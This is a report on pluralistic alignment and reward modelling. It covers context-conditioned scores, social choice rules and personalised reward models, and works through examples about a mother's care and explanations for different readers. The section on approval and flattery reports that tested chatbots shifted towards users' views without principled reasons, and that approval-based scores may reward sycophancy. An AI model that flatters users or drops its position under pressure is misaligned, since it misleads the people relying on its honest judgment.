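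Some evidence suggests that current scorers favour particular values. In *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o wrote pairs of answers that took opposite sides on topics from the World Values Survey, an international study of people's beliefs. Four judges and two trained reward models chose between them. Without information about the user, the scorers leaned strongly towards secular values and preferred long, confident answers. This secular leaning ran against the values of about 54% of the survey's 94,000 respondents, who fell into the two groups that the researchers classed as traditional.

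The raters behind reward models are also a narrow group. *Personalisation within bounds* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) reports that five contractors supplied half the data for one OpenAI project, and about 20 workers supplied 80% of the data for an Anthropic project. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues call this the "tyranny of the crowdworker".

Recruiting more varied raters would change whose values a single ranking favours, but the ranking would still favour some values over others. This counts against a single standard only if "standard" means a fixed ranking of answers, which must put either the advice to move in together or the advice to choose a care home first. A rule such as "give advice that fits the asker's values" is also a single standard, but the argument doesn't apply to it because it ranks the answers differently for the two askers.

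### Three aims and what a score would have to measure

Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three ways a chatbot can be pluralistic. It can present the range of reasonable answers, adapt to a chosen perspective, or give each answer as often as a given population would. Each needs a different kind of score.

They call presenting the range *Overton pluralism*, after the "Overton window", a political science term for the ideas the public considers acceptable. Researchers could survey people about the mother's care, group the replies, and keep the positions that enough people consider reasonable. Suppose there are four: moving in together, a care home, paid help in the mother's own house, and leaving the choice to her. If an answer presents three of these and one position from outside the window, it covers 75% of the window, and 75% of its positions are reasonable. A judge could combine the two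 figures into one number without knowing who is asking. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes training a single small model to cover many perspectives in this way.

Ordinary votes may not produce such a score, because people tend to prefer assertive answers. Someone also has to decide what belongs in the window. If the window is too wide, the chatbot will present a fringe view as the equal of a well-supported one. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each position has. *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (2026) raises a different problem, that several answers can share the same framing of the question. For example, if every position in the survey treats the matter as the child's decision, an answer can cover the whole window without considering that the decision might be the mother's.

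In *steerable pluralism*, the chatbot receives a perspective, such as a religious tradition or a set of priorities, and has to answer faithfully from it. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that changing the answer isn't enough, since a chatbot can respond to the label "Catholic" with a stereotype. The score has to take the perspective as an input, which makes it context-conditioned, r(x, c, y), where c includes the asker's values.

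In *Steerable Pluralism*, Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a system of this kind. A language model rates each answer on attributes such as loyalty and liberty, and the system picks the answer closest to the user's target. If the target is 0.9 for loyalty and 0.3 for liberty, an answer rated 0.8 and 0.4 is 0.14 away and one rated 0.3 and 0.9 is 0.85 away, so the system picks the first. This distance is itself a single number for each answer, although Adams and colleagues object that scalar rewards reflect preferences only on average. Their system is pluralistic because the target differs from user to user.

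Steering scorers is still unreliable. When Ghate and colleagues gave them a user's full profile, with about 200 statements of values and four of style, the best scorer chose the right answer about 75% of the time. With only the relevant statements, accuracy was over 99%. The second figure is inflated because the researchers had kept only conversations that GPT-4.1, a model closely related to one of the scorers, got right under the same condition. The gap still suggests that scorers have trouble finding the values that matter in a long description.

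*Distributional pluralism* requires a chatbot to give each answer as often as a chosen population would. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* writes the aim as

P_M(y | x, g) ≈ P_H(y | x, g)

where P_M is the model's probability of giving answer y to question x, and P_H is the frequency of that answer among people in group g. Suppose 60% of a population would recommend moving in together and 40% a care home. A chatbot that always recommends moving in together fails badly, yet each of its answers is one that most people would give. The failure shows up only when someone collects many answers and compares their frequencies.

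No score for single answers can correct this on its own. If the chatbot recommends moving in together with probability p, its average score is

p × r(move in) + (1 − p) × r(care home)

This is a straight line in p. The best policy is therefore to recommend moving in together every time if it scores higher than the care home, and never if it scores lower. If the scores are equal, every mixture is equally good, so a 60–40 split is never the unique best policy.

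In practice, the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model can produce a mixture of answers. If the starting model recommends each of two options half the time and the penalty has a weight of 1, a score gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, gives a 60–40 split. With the same scores, halving the weight changes the split to about 69–31. The mixture comes from the penalty, which depends on the model's probabilities for all its answers.

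Sorensen and colleagues found that training models on instructions or human feedback moved the distribution of their answers away from that of people's answers. They compared several models' answers to multiple-choice survey questions with people's, using a distance that is zero when the distributions match. For Google's Gemma 7B, the distance from the US public's answers rose from 0.36 to 0.52 after this training. Across the opinion survey and a personality test, the distance rose in all but one comparison. These models are small or old, and for many open-ended requests nobody knows how often people would give each answer.

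Jiang and colleagues found a related problem in creative writing. They had 25 models each write 50 answers to "Write a metaphor about time", and the answers formed two main groups, one describing time as a river and the other as a weaver. A judge that reads one answer at a time has no reason to mark down a good river metaphor. The researchers had no matching set of human answers, so the experiment shows that the models' answers were repetitive, but not that they differed from what people would write.

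Matching a population's distribution of opinions is useful for simulating a survey but less useful for giving advice, because each person who asks would get a random draw from other people's opinions, including harmful ones if enough people hold them.

### Keeping one score, or changing what it measures

Some researchers accept that people's values differ but still keep a single ranking. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) want developers to choose openly how to combine judgements, instead of defaulting to a training formula that in effect applies a Borda count. Their example has 23 voters and three options, which this report names after the options in the care decision.

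| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Move in | Care home | Paid help |
| 4 | Move in | Paid help | Care home |
| 9 | Care home | Paid help | Move in |
| 4 | Paid help | Move in | Care home |
| 2 | Paid help | Care home | Move in |

Each of the three options wins under a different voting rule. The Borda count, with two points for a first choice and one for a second, gives paid help 25 points, the care home 24 and moving in 20. Instant runoff removes paid help, which has the fewest first choices, and moving in then beats the care home by 12 votes to 11. Ranked pairs compares the options two at a time. Moving in beats the care home 12–11, the care home beats paid help 13–10, and paid help beats moving in 15–8. These results form a cycle, so the rule drops the narrowest one, and the care home wins.

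Conitzer and colleagues propose that a panel rank the answers to each request and that an explicit rule combine the rankings before the reward model learns from them. Alternatively, a model could predict each person's rating, and a formula could combine the predictions. Sorensen and colleagues give a family of such formulas:

w = (average of uᵢ^(1−α))^(1/(1−α))

Here uᵢ is the answer's value to person i, and a higher α gives more weight to the people the answer serves worst. The formula is the ordinary average at α = 0, is replaced by the geometric mean at α = 1, and approaches the lowest value as α grows. Suppose one answer is worth 9 to four people and 1 to a fifth, while another is worth 6 to all five. The first answer scores higher than the second at α = 0 (7.4 against 6) but lower at α = 1 (5.8 against 6). Both results are single context-free scores, and the choice of α makes the value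 judgement visible. But the formula assumes that a 9 means the same for everyone.

Conitzer and colleagues also consider rules that select several answers, which the chatbot could list, and separate AI systems for groups that disagree. Separate systems could divide people unnecessarily or conflict with one another, and a government may need one system for all its citizens. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) similarly treats alignment as a search for fair principles for incorporating people's diverse values.

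Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, question whether preferences are the right thing to combine. Raters usually judge whether an answer follows instructions or causes harm, rather than report what they want for themselves. Tan and colleagues call these judgements of "goodness-of-a-kind". The choice of what to combine also affects whose view should count. If users say they would enjoy a chatbot that reproduces copyrighted stories, a majority vote measures their enjoyment but not whether the chatbot ought to do it. Tan and colleagues suggest the copyright holders might deserve a veto.

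They conclude that an AI system should meet standards suited to its role and negotiated by the people it affects. They suggest that a good assistant admits uncertainty about what the user values, respects other people's interests, and doesn't pretend to know the best option when a choice is hard. On this view, the best reply about the mother might explain what each option involves and ask what she wants. The two askers could agree that this is good assistance while disagreeing about what to do, and a judge could score both conversations by the same standard.

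The standard isn't neutral, however. Someone who regards care at home as a duty may not want an assistant that treats it as optional. Tan and colleagues expect people to agree on such norms more easily than on one scale for all outcomes. If people can't agree, developers could use norms that people would hypothetically accept, or build separate systems where this does little harm to others. Relying on hypothetical agreement gives a lot of power to whoever predicts what people would accept.

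### Facts and limits that apply to everyone

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, argue against pluralists that developers should first train for competence within fixed constraints of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and adapt to people's values only in ways that meet these requirements. In their view, a chatbot should adapt its examples, its tone and its advice on trade-offs such as individual freedom against family obligation, but it should not tell users that bribery is fine because most people around them think so.

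Pluralists can accept that accuracy doesn't vary with the asker, since they claim only that quality depends *partly* on values. But Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if a significant part of the population would agree with it, whereas for factual questions the evidence should decide. Kazeev and Phan point out that substantial minorities in rich democracies reject evolution or the safety of vaccines. Without a further restriction, an Overton-pluralistic chatbot would have to present these views as reasonable.

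The case for moral limits is strongest when a model is meant to copy a population's opinions. Kazeev and Phan cite a UNICEF estimate that about 30% of adults worldwide think a child's upbringing requires physical punishment. A chatbot that matched this distribution would endorse physical punishment in about three answers out of ten. Sorensen and colleagues already allow for top-down safety restrictions, so the dispute is partly about whether moral limits or pluralism should take priority.

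Critics may reply that the floor is itself a product of one culture. Kazeev and Phan answer that each part can be tested against something other than public opinion: accuracy against reality, competence against outcomes, honesty against what the model itself represents as true, and lawfulness against whether rules apply predictably. This works well for accuracy but less well for physical punishment, which they note is legal in the home in over 130 jurisdictions. Evidence of harm is relevant to the advice, but somebody still has to decide how much the harm matters. Kazeev and Phan accept that choosing between contested goals is a value judgement, so the floor excludes less than they seem to want.

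In a 2024 paper, *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, Kirk and colleagues combine personalisation with limits in three tiers. The law forbids some outputs for everyone, such as incitement to genocide. Each company then sets further limits, for example on political extremes. Within both sets of limits, users can adapt the chatbot to their values and tastes. A single number can represent this arrangement if every forbidden answer scores below every permitted one. But one company's policy may set the limits for hundreds of millions of people, which again raises the question of whose standard applies. *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* calls for public procedures that respect rights and let people challenge the limits.

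### Approval and flattery

If developers score answers by each user's approval, they may reward flattery. Users say they want accuracy, but in the moment they often reward agreement over correction, as Kazeev and Phan argue. A chatbot trained on the first asker's votes could learn to say that care homes are always neglectful, and one trained on the second asker's votes could learn to say that parents always prefer care homes.

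A chatbot that echoes every user can look pluralistic. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026) point out in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* that its answers will reproduce the whole range of opinion across its users. If 60% of them favour moving in together and say so, 60% of its answers will favour it too. The answers will match the population's views, but no user will encounter an opposing one.

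Vishwarupe and colleagues, who are pluralists, reply that disagreement has to stay visible within each conversation. They think a chatbot should say when its view is one of several, point out conflicts between values, and change its position only for a principled reason. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o on a few hundred prompts about contested values, and found that both shifted towards the user's view and seldom gave a principled reason for doing so. The study is small, and the researchers acknowledge that the test depends on someone's judgment of what counts as a principled reason.

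They also argue that whether a chatbot was right to change its position depends on how it got from one turn to the next. A judge that reads only the final answer can't tell whether the chatbot gave way to an argument or to the user's irritation. A judge that reads the whole conversation could tell the difference and still report one number. The objection is therefore to what the judge reads and to using approval as the score's target.

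A context-conditioned score needn't be based on approval. The asker's sense of duty could count in favour of recommending care at home, while an answer that confirms a false belief about care homes could still lose marks. Kirk and colleagues don't claim that personalisation always gives users what they would endorse on reflection, and they list reinforcing biases among its risks.

Kazeev and Phan would score outcomes where possible, such as whether medical advice improves health. They acknowledge that a score based on health alone would reward a lie, such as an exaggerated promise, if it persuaded a patient to keep taking a treatment that works. They therefore make honesty a constraint that good outcomes can't outweigh.

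### Shared standards behind different ratings

People may also share more standards than their ratings suggest. Zhang and colleagues often found disagreements over length and format, but these are weak evidence of different moral or political values, since the raters may have pictured different readers. Other raters may have no stable preference, as Ghafouri and colleagues argue. Treating every disagreement as a conflict of values would exaggerate how much pluralism a chatbot needs.

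Pluralists reply that agreement on general standards can hide disagreement about how to apply them. Both askers may want advice that is "fair" to the whole family, but one means that children should repay their parents' care, and the other that nobody should sacrifice a career. Vishwarupe and colleagues make a similar point using Wittgenstein's view that a word gets its meaning from its use. The pluralist argument also depends on only some differences in values being lasting, and the care decision plausibly involves one.

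### Which scores the argument rules out

If each asker can rank the answers, differences in values or purpose rule out only a context-free score that is meant to represent everyone's ranking. A context-free score can still be used to find a compromise or to measure how well an answer covers the reasonable positions. However, scoring individual answers is not enough on its own to match a population, even when the score depends on who is asking.

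The case against scalar scores themselves also depends on the claim that some values can't be weighed against each other. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that this claim is incompatible with methods that trade one objective off against another, as most of machine learning does. Tan and colleagues think scalar rewards suit narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people are willing to weigh quality against cost, but not choices in which a person can't rank the options. An asker torn between duty and independence may be unable to weigh them, like the editor who couldn't weigh readability against exactness. This difficulty would arise even if everyone had the same values, so disagreement between people isn't evidence for it.

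## Scores that take the user and the purpose into account

The most direct way to fix a preference reversal is to add the context c to the score's inputs. The score r(x, c, y) still gives each answer one number in a given context, but it can rank the short explanation A first for the journalist and the technical explanation B first for the student. This approach requires accurate scores within each context and a separate source for the context, because the five-word request doesn't include it.

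### Two sources of error

Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) separate these two tasks mathematically in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*. They define the intent i as what the asker wants from the answer, and write the value of an answer y as u(i, y). The request x is only a partial statement of the intent, so many intents can lead to the same request, some more often than others. A context z, such as "for a newspaper article", narrows them down.

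Let Δ(z) be the true difference in value between two answers in context z, and let p(z) be the share of people sending the request who are in that context. The scorer has its own estimates of both, D(z) and q(z). The true average difference is the sum of p(z) × Δ(z) over all contexts, and the scorer's estimate is the sum of q(z) × D(z). Pitis and colleagues show that the gap between the two is at most

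Σ p(z) × |Δ(z) − D(z)| + Σ |D(z)| × |p(z) − q(z)|

The first sum measures the scorer's error in judging answers when it is given the context. The second measures its error in inferring the context, and a wrong inference counts for more when the scorer rates the answers very differently.

Suppose A is 2 points better than B for journalists and 2 points worse for students, and half the askers are journalists. The true average difference is 0. A scorer estimates the differences as 1.5 and −2 and assumes that 80% of askers are journalists, so its estimate of the average is 0.8 × 1.5 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.8. The first sum, which measures error in the estimated differences, is 0.25. The second, which measures error in the assumed shares of journalists and students, is 1.05. More labelled comparisons would mainly reduce the first sum. To reduce the second, the designer has to find out more about who is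 asking, for instance with a question or a settings page.

For a single asker, the second sum becomes the difference between the scorer's scores in the true context and in the guessed one. A scorer that judges answers for students perfectly is still wrong by 3.5 points if it mistakes the student for the journalist. If it mistakes a newspaper journalist for a radio journalist, it may make no error, because the same answer suits both. A designer therefore needs only the facts that would change the scores.

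The bound follows from simple algebra and doesn't establish which sum is larger in practice. The designer can also shift error between finding the context and judging the answers. With no context, all the error is in judging, while with the context "the preferred answer is B", judging is trivial and all the difficulty is in finding the context. Pitis and colleagues suspect that contexts between these extremes are useful, and that raters' time might be better spent describing contexts than ranking answers to ambiguous requests.

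### Preference reversals as a test

To find out whether scorers use context, Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write more than 20,000 comparisons in which each context is paired with another that reverses which answer is preferred. In one example, the request is for a five-paragraph essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One answer covers nutrition and the history of Hawaiian pizza, and the other covers sales and supply chains. The context is either a one-sentence criterion, such as considering the economic impact on the food industry, or a scenario. In one scenario a student needs the essay for a nutrition class, and in the other for a business studies competition.

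| Scorer | No context | Stated criterion | Described scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 90.1% | 74.8% |
| Llama 3 Instruct 70B | 52% | 92.5% | 81.1% |
| 7B reward model, before training on reversals | 51% | 86.7% | 74.9% |
| The same model, after training | 51% | 98.5% | 96.2% |
| People (100 comparisons of each kind) | – | 97% | 95% |

Without context, every model scored close to 50%, because the request and the answers contain no clue to the right choice. Scenarios were harder than criteria, since the scorer first has to work out what a nutrition teacher would want from the essay.

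The trained model's results overstate its ability, because GPT-4 Turbo wrote both its training data and the test, and the researchers designed the comparisons to be easy for anyone who knew the context. On a dataset that other researchers built, in which the context also determines the choice, the model still scored 78.7%, well above its 67.9% before training and GPT-4 Turbo's 64.0%.

Some scorers ignored even blunt context. Pitis and colleagues added an instruction that answers should be nonsense and ratings random. A scorer that followed it would agree with the usual labels half the time, but Prometheus-2, a judge trained to apply stated criteria, agreed with them 88% of the time on one dataset. Another instruction asked for bad examples, which should have reversed most verdicts. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 Instruct still agreed with the usual labels 87% of the time, almost the same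 as with no instruction. GPT-4 Turbo did much better on the same tests, agreeing 49% of the time when told to rate randomly and 31% when asked for bad examples. The model trained on reversals scored 54% and 29%, but on Chatbot Arena votes its agreement fell only to 52% when bad examples were requested.

**Inferring the context.** The team also invented five user profiles and had GPT-4 Turbo choose answers as each user would. It then wrote a description of the user from a few of these choices, and the trained model used the description to predict the user's other choices. Average accuracy rose from 53% with no profile to 64% after two choices, 70% after eight and 76% after 32. With the true profile, it was 80%. For one user whose tastes conflicted with the model's defaults, accuracy rose from 31% to 76%. These users are unusually easy to learn about, because one language model made all their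 choices from a fixed description.

Real votes were less predictable. On 1,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, the trained model agreed with the voter 77.2% of the time without context and 78.1% with a context that GPT-4 had guessed from the request and the answers. When GPT-4 also saw the vote before writing the context, agreement reached 90.9%. A context written that way can reveal the vote, so the last figure is too high. But the context guessed without the vote added only 0.9 points, which suggests that finding the right context was a large part of the difficulty.

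### Scorers that are told what the user wants

Later tests confirm that scorers use context, though often badly. In Ghate and colleagues' EVALUESTEER test, giving the best scorer a user's full profile raised its accuracy from 42% to about 75%, but it was far more accurate when given only the relevant facts.

The scorers also gave style too much weight. When one answer matched the user's values and the other their preferred style, all six scorers favoured the matching style, by 33 percentage points on average. The bias remained when the researchers cut the list of values in each profile to four statements, the same number as for style. For the person deciding about a mother's care, such a scorer might favour advice in the right tone over advice that respects their sense of duty.

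Users can also put the context in the request itself. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) had language models write four answers to each of 1,097 requests, differing in formality, length, technicality, objectivity and structure. Models then rewrote each request four times so that each version called for a different answer. One version of a question about armed robbery calls for a precise legal definition, and another calls for an explanation to give at a community safety workshop for teenagers.

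The best of 24 reward models and judges chose correctly in 70% of pairs. When picking the right answer out of four, the best was correct 49% of the time, compared with 25% for random picks. A 235-billion-parameter Qwen model achieved the 49% by ranking all four answers at once, but it gave the same ranking for three phrasings of a request only 16% of the time. An ordinary reward model with 8 billion parameters picked the right answer almost as often and was consistent 58% of the time. The requests and answers are synthetic, and Zhou and Li checked only a fifth of the items by hand, so some errors may come from the test rather than the models.

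Results look much better when the scorer receives a criterion drawn from the answers. *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (Jia, Song and colleagues, 2025) used 10,794 Arena comparisons on creative and everyday topics. For each pair, GPT-4o proposed criteria that would favor one answer and criteria that would favor the other. Overall, the criteria favoring the answers voters chose were no different from those favoring the answers they rejected, since some voters wanted detail and others wanted brevity.

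The team trained small reward models to apply these criteria. A 4-billion-parameter model chose the matching answer 97.3% of the time, compared with 92.0% for GPT-4.1. These figures concern only the first sum in the bound. GPT-4o wrote the criteria with both answers in view, so they come close to specifying which one to choose, whereas real users say what they want before they see any answers. The models are still useful for a leaderboard where visitors state their own criteria. When Jia and colleagues ranked chatbots once for long answers and once for short ones, the two rankings were almost opposite (Kendall's tau = −0.83).

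### Learning from a user's past choices

Most people won't write out their criteria, so many researchers try to learn them from past choices. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) describes a system that explains a user's earlier choices, turns the explanations into a written persona, and adds the most informative examples to the scorer's prompt. Other methods adjust the reward model itself. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) tests how well a reward model adapts to new users from a few comparisons, 50 per person in a dataset of Reddit post summaries. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) proposes training the model further at the moment of use, but tests this on constructed preferences. In one of its three datasets, each "user" is a combination of existing reward models.

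Giving a scorer a user's unprocessed history can make it less accurate. In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) paired an answer that met one user's known criteria with one designed to miss them. Without any information about the user, the best scorer, Gemini 3 Flash, chose correctly in 72–76% of cases. Part of this success probably came from general quality, since human raters also found the answers that met the criteria somewhat more helpful. Accuracy fell when the researchers added ten of the user's earlier questions to the input. It recovered, and often passed the original level, when a separate model first turned the history into criteria for the current question. Pitis and colleagues recommend this two-step procedure.

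Human ratings are harder to match. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) reports that trained reward models reached a rank correlation of only about 0.3 with people's ratings of personalised answers, and that strong judges such as GPT-5.4 did no better. The raters agreed only moderately with one another.

**Choices by real users.** The most encouraging results come from *UXBench Pro* (Hong, Lei and colleagues, 2026), which used logs from a large Chinese AI assistant to test scorers on 800 pairs of answers. Users had shown which answer they preferred by choosing between the two or by having one regenerated. A judge trained on such data agreed with the users 76.9% of the time, and 81.9% when it was also given a short profile of the user. Ten human annotators, who didn't see the profiles, averaged 82.7%.

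Most of the gain came from pairs whose answers differed in how well they fitted the user's preferred style, where accuracy rose from 62% to 76%. On pairs that depended on a long-term preference, it rose from 78.5% to 84.5%. On pairs that depended on the user's current situation or underlying need, the profile made no difference, and the trained judge was already right more than 80% of the time. General-purpose models such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 scored 55–65% without a profile, and they too improved mainly on style when given one.

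The mere presence of a user profile can also change a judge's verdict. Hong and colleagues had judges compare chatbot answers written with and without the user's profile. Judges preferred the answer written without it 62.5% of the time when they did not see the profile, and 54.8% of the time when they did. A scrambled profile still produced 43% of this shift. A change in score when the judge sees a profile is therefore not enough to show that the score fits the user.

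In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested personalised models on the people they were personalised for. They invited back 530 participants in PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries had described themselves and rated chatbots' answers. Each participant talked to four unlabelled models. One was a standard Llama model, one was trained further on everyone's ratings, one was also trained on the participant's own ratings, and one was given a description of the participant in its prompt.

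After the first answers, participants chose the individually trained model 31.8% of the time, the one trained on everyone's ratings 28.5%, the standard model 22.0% and the one with the description 17.7%. After whole conversations, the individually trained model led the one trained on everyone's ratings by 1.5 points out of 100. Most of the benefit came from varied human feedback, and learning about the individual added little. The descriptions seem to have failed largely because they led to shorter answers.

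GPT-4o also simulated each participant. When it was shown the real conversations, it picked the participant's favourite model 40% of the time, compared with 25% for a random pick. The participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on the favourite 69% of the time. A method that adapts well to simulated users may therefore fail with real ones.

### What people say they value and what they reward

A chatbot's settings may let users state whether they want accurate, creative or concise answers. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, by Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), examines how much such statements reveal about the answers people rate highly. It uses the original PRISM data from 1,396 people, who first rated the importance of seven qualities, including factuality, creativity and safety, and then rated 29,347 answers from 21 models to their own requests.

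Among answers to the same request, length had the strongest association with ratings, though the survey had not mentioned it. Answers that were one standard deviation longer were rated 5.6 points higher out of 100. Lists and headings were associated with ratings 1.9 points higher, and refusals or disclaimers with ratings 2.1 points lower. The models had instructions to keep answers under 50 words, so participants were mostly choosing between short answers that differed only slightly in length.

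Chen and colleagues then tested whether people who called a quality important gave it more weight in their ratings. When they measured the quality from the text, for example by using the density of names and numbers for factuality, the average effect was 0.09 points (95% interval −0.08 to 0.25). When they instead used other participants' opinions of the model that wrote the answer, the effect was 0.93 points. People who valued creativity, for example, tended to favour models that others found creative.

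The gap between stated and revealed priorities comes partly from poor measurement. How factual people found an answer had almost no connection with its density of names and numbers, but a clear connection with its length. People's opinions of a model also reflect its general quality, but an effect of 0.29 points remained after the researchers removed the part common to all seven qualities.

Specific complaints were more informative about length. People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight, and those who had asked for longer answers gave it more. Their relative priorities among the seven qualities added no detectable information. The reasons people gave for a choice also revealed little about features such as length, but agreed closely with how they perceived the answer. Someone who chose an answer "because it was helpful" had usually rated it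 as helpful, but a designer couldn't learn from that reason what had made it seem helpful.

**Predicting a person's next choice.** The team also tried to predict which answers people would prefer in conversations left out of the training data. A model with the same weights for everyone ordered 65.8% of pairs correctly. The table shows how accuracy changed when the team added information about the person, or improved the shared model instead.

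| Change to the common model | Effect on accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Demographics and experience with AI | −0.55 |
| Stated priorities, linked to text features | −0.23 |
| Personal weights learned from other conversations | −0.02 |
| Stated priorities, linked to others' opinions of the models | +0.02 |
| The person's written wishes for an AI | +0.06 |
| Written feedback from other conversations | +0.13 |
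| Liking for particular models in other conversations | +0.13 |
| A more flexible common model, with no personal information | +1.11 |

Among the personal additions, only the written feedback had a 95% interval entirely above zero, and the researchers did not correct the intervals for multiple comparisons.

These gains are tiny even though people differed. Their weights on length averaged 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17. If the weights follow a bell curve, only about 9% of people would prefer the shorter of two otherwise similar answers, so a common score already ranks such answers correctly for most people.

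The data on each person were also too sparse, since half the participants had six conversations or fewer. When Chen and colleagues estimated a person's weights separately from two halves of their conversations, the two sets hardly correlated (0.02). Simulations in which people really differed by the estimated amount gave similarly low correlations, so six conversations are too few to measure personal tastes, and the result doesn't show that they are absent.

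The figure of 0.13 points comes from 2023 models, short answers and brief sessions. Hong and colleagues found a gain of five points with a different kind of profile and a specially trained judge, so 0.13 isn't a general limit on personalisation. The study behind the 0.13 figure is also better evidence about lasting tastes than about purposes. For most features, weights varied at least as much between one person's conversations as they did between people. A journalist may want A for an article and B for a statistics course, and a profile of lasting tastes wouldn't capture that difference.

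### Group labels and private facts

Group membership is often a poor substitute for missing personal data. If 55% of younger users prefer A and 55% of older users prefer B, a score that relies on age will be wrong for 45% of each group. Demographic information made predictions worse in Chen and colleagues' study. In Kirk and colleagues' experiment, models prompted with only demographics averaged 52 out of 100 in ratings, compared with 59 for models that also had a summary of the person's preferences and past conversations.

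The profiles that helped Hong and colleagues' judge are also coarse. They record age group, region, schooling, stage of life, device price range, how heavily the person uses AI, and how often they click "like" or "dislike". From these, a judge could learn that rural users with cheap phones want simple explanations, and then choose answer A for a statistician who lives in a village. The statistician could not easily notice the mistake. A written persona, unlike a list of learned weights, at least lets the user read and correct the system's assumptions.

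The PRISM-X participants also cared about how a system learns about them. On average, they rated the acceptability of methods based on explicit ratings or stated preferences at 74 out of 100, compared with 53 for methods that infer preferences without asking. They considered the use of chat history helpful but rated it lower for their sense of autonomy, and they liked inferences from psychological traits or bodily signals least. Ghate and colleagues call for explicit consent and for users to be able to inspect and delete their profiles. They also warn that a system that can adapt to someone's values could use the same knowledge to push that person towards an ideology.

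A scorer can often take the user's purpose into account without a stored profile. The student can write "I have an exam tomorrow", and the scorer can use the sentence for this request without keeping it. The scorer then doesn't have to guess the purpose from the student's age or phone, but this works only if the student thinks to mention the exam and the scorer uses that information.

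## Attribute scores, distributions and rubrics in place of one number

A context-conditioned score can rank answer A first for the journalist and answer B first for the student, but neither person can see why or correct a mistake. Several proposed replacements for a single score keep more information about each answer by scoring its qualities separately, recording how much opinions of it vary, or checking it against written criteria.

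### Attribute scores and weights

An attribute-based scorer takes in a request and an answer and outputs several numbers, z₁, z₂ and so on, one for each attribute. A second component takes in the request x and the context c, if anyone has supplied it, and outputs a weight for each attribute. The answer's final score is

w₁(x, c) × z₁ + w₂(x, c) × z₂ + …

Suppose A scores 3 for readability and 1 for exactness, while B scores 2 and 3. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, which might suit the journalist, A gets 2.6 and B gets 2.2. With weights of 0.4 and 0.6, which might suit the student, A gets 1.8 and B gets 2.6. A ranks higher when readability has more than two-thirds of the weight. The attribute scores are the same for both people, so a developer can learn them from everyone's judgements. Each user or purpose then needs only a few weights.

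Some reasonable choices are out of reach of any weights. Suppose a scorer rates three other explanations from 0 to 10.

| Answer | Readability | Exactness |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 9 | 2 |
| Formal | 2 | 9 |
| Balanced | 5 | 5 |

The balanced answer is a sensible choice for someone who wants some of each attribute, since neither of the other answers beats it on both. But if the weights add up to 1, the balanced answer always scores 5, and the higher-scoring of the other two always gets at least 5.5.

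A chatbot could average 5.5 on both attributes by sending the simple answer half the time and the formal one half the time. This is one defence of the weighted sum, and it may satisfy a developer who looks only at averages, but each reader gets only one answer. Other rules can select the balanced answer. Multiplying the two ratings, for example, gives it 25 and each of the others 18.

The result also depends on the scales. Taking the square root of every rating keeps the order on each attribute, but with equal weights the balanced answer then scores slightly higher, 2.24 to 2.21. A weighted sum therefore makes sense only if the gaps between attribute scores measure how much better one answer is than another, which Bradley–Terry training doesn't guarantee.

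**Learned weights.** *PRISM* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2026), which is unrelated to the PRISM dataset of chatbot ratings, learns both the scores and the weights from comparisons. It attaches eight small scoring heads to a fixed language model without specifying what each should measure, then trains a router to set the heads' weights for each request. After training, one head did best on humour and storytelling and another on rigour and factual accuracy.

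They used several kinds of reward to train three small language models and tested the results on Arena-Hard v2.0, a set of difficult requests.

| Reward used in training | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 1.2 | 2.55 | 12.7 |
| Single Bradley–Terry score | 2.3 | 4.05 | 19.1 |
| Eight scores, equal weights | 2.75 | 5.0 | 18.7 |
| Eight scores, learned weights | 3.05 | 6.15 | 19.2 |

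Learned weights beat equal weights each time, but for the strongest of the three models they were only 0.1 points better than a single score.

### A spread of values for each answer

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional preference learning to detect hidden context. In one version, the reward model outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each answer. The predicted probability that a rater chooses A over B is

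Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ converts a distance on the bell curve into a probability. Another version divides the probability among a set of evenly spaced values, so the spread can have any shape.

Votes on a single pair aren't enough to estimate the spread σ. If raters split evenly between A and B, the two answers could have equal means and any spreads. Comparisons with other answers give information about the spreads. Suppose everyone values answer C at 2. If everyone values A at 3, A always beats C. If half the raters value A at 5 and the other half at 1, its average is still 3, but it beats C only half the time.

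The method detected the two instructions in Anthropic's mixed data on helpfulness and harmlessness, although nobody had labelled them. Siththaranjan and colleagues measured the share of variation in value that comes from the answers rather than from hidden context. This share was 0.89 for the helpfulness comparisons and 0.77 for the harmlessness ones, but only 0.53 for the two combined.

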